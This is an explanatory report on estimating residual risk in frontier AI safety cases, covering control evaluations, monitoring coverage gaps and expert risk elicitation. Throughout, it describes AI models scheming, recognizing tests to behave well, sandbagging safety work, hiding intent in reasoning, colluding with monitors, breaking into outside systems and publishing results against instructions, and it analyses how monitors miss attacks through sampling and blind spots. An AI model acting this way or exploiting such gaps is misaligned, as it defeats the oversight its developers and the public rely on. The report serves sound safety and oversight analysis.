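| What the safety case credits | Risk it reports | Risk if the model does scheme | Risk it can still support if the controls prove useless |
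|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Controls only | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Both | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

A safety case that relies only on alignment fails if the developer is wrong about alignment. The developer may get no warning, since a scheming model would behave well for as long as that served its goals. If the developer instead assumes the model is misaligned and it turns out to be well behaved, the developer has wasted time and money reviewing harmless logs and perhaps held back a useful model. The dangerous assumption in a control case is that the red team's attacks were about as good as the model's would be.

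Crediting both the model's good intentions and the monitoring gives by far the lowest figure. This is legitimate if the developer has separate evidence for each, but the evidence often overlaps. A model that has behaved well for months under close monitoring may have good intentions, or the monitoring may have deterred it from misbehaving. A developer who uses that record to support the 2%, and then multiplies by 5% for the monitoring, may be counting the monitoring twice.

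The 5% figure must also come from tests in which someone tries to get past the controls. A monitor that catches 95% of an honest model's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of deliberate attempts to do harm.

### When a test result carries over to real use

A red team has to be at least as capable as the model it stands in for, and this is getting harder for people. Few human testers could match GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour break-in to AISI's hardened network, so an all-human team may underestimate what such a model could do to its developer's systems.

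The testers could ask the model to help them, but the result would then depend on whether it performs as well as it can. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since *AI #194*, a weekly review of AI news (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A developer can at least compare testers' results with and without the model's help. If the model adds nothing in an area where it normally beats the testers, the developer should find out why before citing the result.

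The red team also needs the access that the model will have, including its tools, network connections, passwords and running time. If a model working inside the company may be able to read documents about how the company monitors it, the testers should have them too. The number of agents tested also matters, because a developer may run thousands of copies at once. Clymer and colleagues separate the risk that one part of an AI system causes a catastrophe alone from the risk that several parts do so together. A test of one agent is evidence only about the first risk.

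Monitoring often works better in a test than in real use because there are fewer sessions to monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, along with many harmless ones. In a test of 200 sessions, it flags 20, and staff read them all promptly. In real use, it watches 100,000 sessions a day and flags 10,000, but staff can read only 1,000. If they choose at random, a harmful session has a 9% chance of being read in time, even though the monitor is as accurate as it was in the test. The developer can hire more reviewers or make the monitor flag fewer sessions, but a less sensitive monitor needs a new test.

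Developers adjust monitors after testing them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes monitoring for a model that can work alone for very long periods. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to make it interrupt users less without weakening the protection. To credit the tuned version in a safety case, OpenAI would have to show that it interrupts less and protects as well as before.

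Some controls rely on a monitor that is itself an AI model. The Google DeepMind paper warns that the safety case can fail if the monitor is misaligned and colludes with the model it watches, which would be a common-cause failure. If the developer lacks good evidence that the monitor is trustworthy, the red team should control the monitor too.

### Harm not stopped in time

Before the test begins, the testers have to decide what counts as a failure of the controls. The Google DeepMind paper calls the definition of undesired outcomes crucial, but adds that a control case makes the problem narrower because the developer doesn't have to define good behavior in general. A failure should be defined as harm that nobody stopped in time, because testers who score only whether monitoring noticed an attempt will overstate the protection.

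Under rules from August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rules apply to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

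If everyone meets these deadlines, the pause can come up to an hour after monitoring detects the first sign of trouble. That would be fast enough to interrupt a 15-hour attack on a network if monitoring detects it within the first 14 hours, but too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in seconds.

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts and monitoring flags 90 of them, but in 30 of those the damage is complete before anyone pauses the model. The controls prevent harm in 60 cases, so the safety case should use a p of 0.4. The detection rate alone would give 0.1.

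Monitoring may also have less evidence to work with in real use. OpenAI's systems examine a model's tool use, its full sequence of actions, and any available written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues thought scheming would be much easier to detect in systems that could reason only in readable language. A careful developer would report how well monitoring works when the written reasoning reveals nothing about the model's intentions, and use that figure for a model it assumes to be hostile.

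### Models that recognize tests

An alignment argument is much weaker if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would misbehave given a real opportunity. The developer runs honeypot tests, and the model never misbehaves in them.

| Chance that a badly inclined model would recognize the tests and behave | Chance that this model is badly inclined, after a clean record |
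|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned nothing. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest.

The upper rows are becoming harder to defend. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

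A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem because the red team supplies the bad intentions. If people choose the model's actions, it doesn't matter whether the model knows it is being tested. The problem returns when the model plays the attacker and might hold back, or when the developer uses the model's own misconduct during tests to estimate how much the monitoring catches.

Tests can also miss bad behavior when the model is not being deceptive. OpenAI gave staff limited access to its long-running model, which it monitored and could pause, and saw unwanted behavior that its standard tests had missed. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and that developers should follow tests with a limited, monitored release.

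After rebuilding the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence that OpenAI had fixed known faults, but it is weaker evidence than a control evaluation would provide. OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so they should do well on them. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behavior in the replay. The original misbehavior came from pursuing assigned tasks too stubbornly, so the replay is little evidence of how a model trying to sabotage its work would behave.

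### Reversible and irreversible harm

Monitoring has to be better when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose monitoring catches half of a model's attempts to insert flaws in a company's software. If the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance that monitoring catches at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Staff can then stop the model, search its earlier work and restore the clean code. But if a single act would do permanent damage, monitoring would miss it half the time, and catching later attempts wouldn't reverse the damage.

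| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance of at least one catch in ten attempts | Average number of attempts that succeed before the first catch | Chance that a single irreversible act goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

(The third column assumes that the model keeps trying until monitoring catches it.)

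A mediocre monitor can therefore be adequate for reversible harm but useless for irreversible harm, so a safety case should treat the two as separate scenarios with separate values of p. For irreversible harm, only controls that work before the act is complete should count, such as a missing network connection or a block that takes effect immediately. For reversible harm, a weekly log review may also count, provided the severity estimate reflects a week of damage.

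If a monitor catches half of all attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten, provided the attempts are independent. But a monitor's mistakes are often consistent. If it always catches half of the possible methods and never catches the others, a model that picks one method at random and uses it ten times has a 50% chance of never being caught. Red teams should therefore report which kinds of attempt got through, along with the overall detection rate.

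Harm can also become irreversible. If a model tampers with the data for its successor, staff who notice before training can throw the data away. If they notice after training, they must train the successor again, and if they have already published its weights, they cannot recall them. Leaks become irreversible sooner. OpenAI's long-running model posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only internally. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

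Balesni and colleagues point out that a short sequence of actions might cause a catastrophe, while a deployed model takes far too many actions for people to check them all. This makes irreversible harm the hardest part of a control case to support with evidence. By the rule of three, to claim that at most 1% of attempts at such harm would succeed, a developer needs about 300 realistic red-team attempts, all blocked.

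### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

A model can attack its developer's systems during training, so a safety case written for release comes too late to address some of these attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development for any model with a Critical capability, regardless of whether the company planned to release it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training. It now believes that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The full safety cases described in the guidelines remain an aspiration for the company.

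According to 卜, the case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- For alignment training, people and software check the training data and repair faulty tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior.
- Containment has to protect both the isolated environment in which the model runs and the research computers that host it. Red teams attack it continuously, and the developer keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
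- Monitoring has to catch known types of misconduct with few misses. High-priority alerts carry a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause improves on the August rules, under which people had to decide to stop. It deals with an alert that arrives while everyone is asleep, but does not help if someone acknowledges the alert and wrongly dismisses it. A developer can test both cases with little effort by sending staff realistic false alerts without warning and timing what happens.

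A member of another team writes a dissent, which must also give an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Clymer and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case.

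However, the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and a delay would cost the company money. Buhl and colleagues describe review by an independent third party as typical of safety cases. Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies read the case and auditors get enough access to check it, which could supply some of that independence. The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account. This gives leaders a reason to prevent incidents but also to play them down, which makes the unalterable records important.

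OpenAI asks for an argument before training continues, which partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers start from a finished model. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case must argue for an outcome, not merely show that the developer followed good practice. OpenAI's guidelines do less to meet this requirement, because most of them are practices. For instance, the monitoring requirement covers known types of misconduct, but the failures OpenAI found in its long-running model were new to the company. A team could follow every guideline and still have no estimate of how often its controls would fail against a model trying to defeat them.

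The guidelines also call for researchers to investigate the cause of a serious failure by experimenting on the training process, and they allow staff to apply to see the original records. OpenAI is to inform affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. Those findings could help other developers, who have few real failures of their own to check their estimates of p against.

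## When a credited control is missing or stops working

Red teams and control evaluations can only measure a control that is running. In daily use, the control may be missing from part of the traffic because someone exempted a group of users, launched a service without it, or switched it off and forgot to turn it back on. *Coverage* is the share of a model's use in which a control is running. The control reduces no risk where it isn't running, however well it did in tests.

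### How a small gap can dominate the total

In the invented example, severe events would occur 0.2 times a year without controls. Three controls, which all fail together about 1.07% of the time, reduce this to about 0.0021. If all three are absent for 2% of the model's use, the sum has two parts:

- Covered use: 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.0107 = about 0.0021 a year
- Uncovered use: 0.02 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.004 a year
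- Total: about 0.0061 a year, or once in about 160 years

| Share of use with no controls | Residual frequency per year | Once in about | Part of the risk that comes from uncovered use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | 470 years | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.0023 | 430 years | 9% |
| 1% | 0.0041 | 240 years | 48% |
| 2% | 0.0061 | 160 years | 66% |
| 10% | 0.0219 | 46 years | 91% |

Improving the controls does much less for a system with a gap like this. With full coverage, halving the share of failures that have a common cause, from 10% to 5%, lowers the residual frequency by 45%. With 2% of use uncovered, the same improvement lowers it by only 16%, while halving the uncovered share to 1% lowers it by 32%.

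A gap raises residual risk far more when it affects every control at once. If only one of the three controls is missing for 2% of use, the residual frequency rises from 0.0021 to 0.0022, because the other two still work. Developers should look first for any single setting that can switch off several controls.

The calculation assumes harmful attempts are spread evenly across the model's use, but attackers who learn of a gap will move to it. If the uncovered 2% of use attracts 20% of the attempts, the residual frequency is about 0.042 a year, or once in 24 years. If only well-vetted staff can reach the uncovered part, it may attract almost none. A safety case should estimate the share of harmful attempts that would meet no controls, rather than rely on the share of traffic.

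Developers leave some gaps on purpose, because monitoring everything is expensive. Anthropic samples its staff's use of Claude, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. One monitor reads 25% of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take a consequential action, while the rate for some other internal traffic is 0.2%. If a model makes ten harmful attempts, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. These probabilities hold only if the model cannot tell which exchanges the monitor will read, and Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the unmonitored use.

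### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed an unintended gap. Anthropic employs contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them, and many vendors had checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

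The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no review system received the traffic. Staff who checked the classifiers' records would have found no sign of failure, because the records contained nothing from these platforms. The only way to find harmful exchanges afterwards was to review the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-team exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts. They found a few conversations with both legitimate and harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

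That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a search of 133 million exchanges might suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. Red-team transcripts are therefore a good place to hide harmful requests, and staff read only 30 of the roughly 378 that the model had flagged. Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible with about 35 harmful transcripts among the 378. The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The conversations were short, but that is reassuring only if an attacker needs sustained help, and Anthropic had no confident view on that in February.

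Anthropic published its February 2026 report, which rated the risk "very low but not negligible," while the gap was open. It now says that the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has changed the February rating to "low" for the same models and classifiers. Most of the evidence in February came from hackers and contractors trying to defeat the classifiers, which were not running on the feedback platforms. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have used a route that had no classifiers instead of finding a jailbreak.

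The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A safety case that cited only this response time would leave out nearly all of the exposure.

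### How an underestimated model lost its monitoring

Misjudging inherent risk can also leave a model without a control, as happened before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers usually decide where to run expensive controls by judging which models are dangerous. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on frontier models used by its staff and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some training runs and other work in which models used tools.

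The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring was not running on it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Such an error affects two terms in the formula for residual risk. The frequency without controls is higher than the developer thinks, and the chance that the controls fail is 1, because nobody turned them on. Suppose a developer exempts a research model from all controls because it seems too weak to need them. If there is a 5% chance that the model is as dangerous as the one in the invented example, the exemption contributes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 severe events a year. The model known to be dangerous contributes 0.0021 with its three controls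 in place, so the exempt model poses almost five times as much risk.

A developer should therefore start monitoring well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. OpenAI's August rules applied only to models at least as capable as Sol, so a model that staff wrongly judged to be weaker could still escape monitoring. A rule based on what the model can reach, such as tools or a network, would be easier to apply correctly, because staff can check a connection more reliably than they can estimate an ability. OpenAI partly adopted this approach for Astra. Once it decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, for any purpose.

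### Test environments that were open to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model gained unauthorized access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organization.

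In the tests, the models' task was to break into fictional targets. To measure their full ability, Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public releases. The models kept their safety training, but Anthropic was mainly relying on the test environment to keep them away from real systems. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the environments.

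The most important control was therefore missing, so even a very good estimate of how well a sealed environment holds would have been useless. Trying to connect to an outside address before each test would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" where it needed several.

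The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three by the following day. It already had the evidence, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

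In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

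Anthropic also tested whether monitoring would have helped. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. But a different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, even if they had been extended to every test. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

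### Faster detection and faster stops

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages, which is meant to reduce the computing power needed for wide coverage. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts applies to this system. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That gives a team short of computing power a reason to ask for an exemption, so a safety case should list the exemptions and who approved them.

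In a September 2026 incident, most of the delay in stopping a model's work came after a person had begun to investigate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how a research model gained limited internet access during training on September 20. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

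By November, OpenAI had built a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35 seconds come from how the servers check for permission, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay. A faster halt would have saved little time in September if staff had still taken two hours to decide. The more important change for that problem is that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

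If Control Room becomes unavailable, the frontier models used for research stop producing output. By contrast, the models on Anthropic's feedback platforms kept running without its classifiers. A control that stops the model when it fails cannot leave a long, unnoticed gap in coverage, but it does nothing about harmful acts that the monitoring misses while it is working.

Anthropic's August changes add safeguards to its tests. A classifier now monitors for a model aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also put similar monitoring into its training environments, extended its review of staff use, and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

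Outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must also follow new practices. By default, the environment has no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and run monitoring that can end the test. These steps would have exposed the open connection if the testers had followed them. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, where people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

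### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case describes the controls as they were when it was written. To keep it valid, the developer can list the conditions the argument depends on, choose an indicator to check each one, and decide in advance which readings will trigger a revision. Researchers call this a *dynamic safety case*. The conditions below follow from the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, while the indicators and triggers are illustrative.

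| Condition | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers check all traffic from people outside the company | The number of exchanges served, compared with the number the classifiers checked | Any difference that staff cannot explain |
| Blocking works on every route to the model | A harmless test request, sent daily by each route, that the classifiers should always block | One request that gets through |
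| Test environments have no internet access | An attempt to connect before each run | One successful connection |
| Unmonitored models are too weak to cause serious harm | Capability tests at regular points in training | A score within a set margin of the threshold |
| Staff can stop a model within an hour | Unannounced drills | One missed deadline |

An indicator of whether a control is working must not depend on that control. Anthropic's flag disabled both the classifiers and their logs, so a count of logged failures would have stayed at zero. A count from the servers that delivered the answers would have shown millions of unchecked exchanges.

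Frequent checks reduce risk because the harm from a gap is proportional to how long it stays open. In the invented example, leaving 2% of use uncovered adds 0.004 severe events if the gap lasts a year, but about 0.00001 if a daily test finds it after one day.

Published triggers for revising risk reports have mostly concerned the model, not its controls. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. A misconfigured filter would not trigger either revision. A regular review might catch it but can also miss it, as Anthropic's February report shows. Its authors reviewed the risk while the classifiers were off and did not think of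 the feedback platforms.

OpenAI applies the framework to models that it has released and to some that only its staff use, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. A research model like the one in the Hugging Face incident could fall outside the framework, and then none of its triggers would apply. OpenAI's later guidelines for safety cases in training are better suited to such models.

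### What a few incidents say about failure rates

In these disclosures, six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but this rate averages over very different tests. In most runs, the model may have had no reason to look beyond its assigned target. When Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well this simulation represents real use. Still, the two rates for Mythos 5 differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, so a writer who uses either rate has to show that the planned use resembles the conditions in which Anthropic measured it.

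The six runs are also not independent, since four of them repeated one test against the same organization. They count as three separate incidents, and the January incident makes four. Even if chance were the only source of error, four incidents in a period would be compatible with a long-run average of about one to ten per period.

The count also depends on how hard the company looked. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found four. The second search found every incident already known, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

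Disclosures are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that investigates itself and publishes the results will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

But a few incidents can rule out very optimistic assumptions. Suppose a developer runs 20 important controls and claims that each has only a one-in-1,000 chance per year of being missing without anyone noticing. The chance of even one such gap in a year would be about 2%, yet Anthropic alone disclosed several within months. Besides the classifier gap and the open test environments, thezvi reports that a filter meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. In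 another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored started agents with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only because the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that other similar problems were more likely to exist. A safety case can allow for this by including the chance of an undiscovered gap in its risk estimate. In the invented example, a 50% chance that all three controls are off for 2% of use adds about 0.002 severe events a year, which nearly doubles the residual risk.

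## Putting a number on residual risk

A developer that allows for an undiscovered gap in its controls has to estimate how likely that gap is. Tests cannot measure that likelihood or show how many criminals would attempt an attack, so analysts use expert judgment. They have adapted three methods to AI: modeling each harm scenario step by step, sorting many hazards into broad bands of likelihood, and attaching probabilities to the claims of a safety case.

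### Scenario models filled in by experts

The most detailed procedure comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks this gives some 560 combinations, so the analysts keep the ones that past incidents or new AI abilities make most relevant.
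2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who have no AI, using incident records and case studies.
4. Pick measurements of AI ability, usually benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with a given score.
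6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Multiplying the factors in the second step gives the expected harm per year. The method starts from a world without AI, so the marginal risk is the increase in expected harm over that baseline.

Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again, without having to reach agreement. The analysts combine the second set of answers mathematically.

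The simulation draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Suppose each of three factors could be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the equivalent range for the product is about seven times higher or lower. But an expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably overrate several factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws all the values in a given run from the same expert's ranges.

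Analysts have to judge how finely to split a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match to a benchmark. But each split can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when answering the broader question, and two experts may picture different routes to the same step.

The SaferAI analysts also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad figures. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This result is mildly encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of incident data.

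### One estimate and the spread behind it

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a cybercrime group is to succeed in developing and deploying malware once it has tricked its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without help from an AI model.

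Nine cybersecurity experts joined a two-hour online workshop, where they worked in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each of five puzzles from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which they took in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. Two experts left halfway, and the analysts excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, so the results for the three hardest puzzles come from only five experts. The table shows their final answers.

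| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Chance of success, Group A | Chance of success, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| About 2 hours | 32–45% | 30% |
| About 4 hours | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5.5 hours | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarize the result as 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Group A reasoned that technical skill is what many criminal groups lack, so a model with that skill would help a great deal. Group B reasoned that real malware work is messier than the benchmark's puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

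The spread is probably wider than the five answers suggest, because members of each group had heard one another's reasons. One expert in Group B cut an answer from 75% to 30% after the group discussed the easiest puzzle. The five answers in the last row look more like two opinions. If everyone had been in one group, they might have settled on either opinion, and the narrow range would have looked like agreement.

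An example with invented figures shows how the disagreement affects an estimate of harm. Suppose 40 attacking groups each make five attempts a year, 30% of attempts get into the company, 40% of those with working malware achieve their aim, and each success costs $10 million. Without AI, the expected loss is $60 million a year. If every attacking group has a model that can solve the hardest puzzle, the expected loss rises to about $91 million using Group B's answer and about $172 million using Group A's. A full estimate would also account for AI's effects on the other factors.

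These figures all measure inherent risk, because the experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the model, through a jailbreak or a copy of the weights. To calculate residual risk, a developer still has to estimate how often the safeguards block that access. If one group in ten gets past them, and the average of the five answers (58%) is right, the loss is about $68 million.

The larger cyber study covers nine scenarios, and nine human experts made estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when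 quantities are multiplied, so if three were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' figure for the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. This was partly because they gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which excluded rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The analysts recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage and present them for other experts to challenge.

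### Broad bands for many hazards

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. They break the plant into parts, use past failures to estimate how often each part fails, and work out which combinations of failures would lead to an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways that aren't on any diagram. The researchers compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

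Their version starts with a checklist of the system's abilities, its areas of knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors suppose it reaches the highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They trace the path from the system to the harm, choose one band for the harm's severity and another for its likelihood, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

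The bands can span a factor of ten or more, because the evidence rarely supports anything finer. They give up detail in exchange for covering more scenarios, which helps in one respect because the residual risk formula counts any unlisted scenario as zero. But a band also hides differences that matter to a developer. In the invented example used throughout, three controls reduce the estimate for a severe event from 0.2 to 0.0021 a year, and a gap covering 2% of use raises it to 0.0061. Both figures fall between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so closing the gap would not change the rating.

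### Probabilities on the claims of a safety case

A developer who already has a written safety case can instead ask how likely each of its claims is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They assessed the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days if someone used it for a new kind of attack. That requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting off the model within one more. The argument has seven components: the evidence for each of the three steps, the assumption for each step that its evidence is relevant, and the assumption that the three steps together are enough.

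To be 95% confident in this small fragment of a much larger case, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With more ordinary illustrative values, from 60% to 90%, confidence in the fragment drops to about 17%.

Multiplication assumes that the claims are independent. A more cautious method, the *sum of doubts*, adds up the chance that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower bound on the chance that all the claims are true. For the five claims at 90% in the earlier example, the bound is 50%, compared with 59% by multiplication. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the lower bound holds without it. However, the bound soon becomes useless as doubts add up. In their example, the doubts total more than 100%, so the bound is zero.

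Claims that rest on the same foundation are more likely to be true together, so multiplying their probabilities tends to understate confidence in the safety case. Common causes have the opposite effect on the calculation for controls, because they make controls more likely to fail together, so multiplying the failure rates understates the risk. A developer who uses both calculations should not apply the same correction to each.

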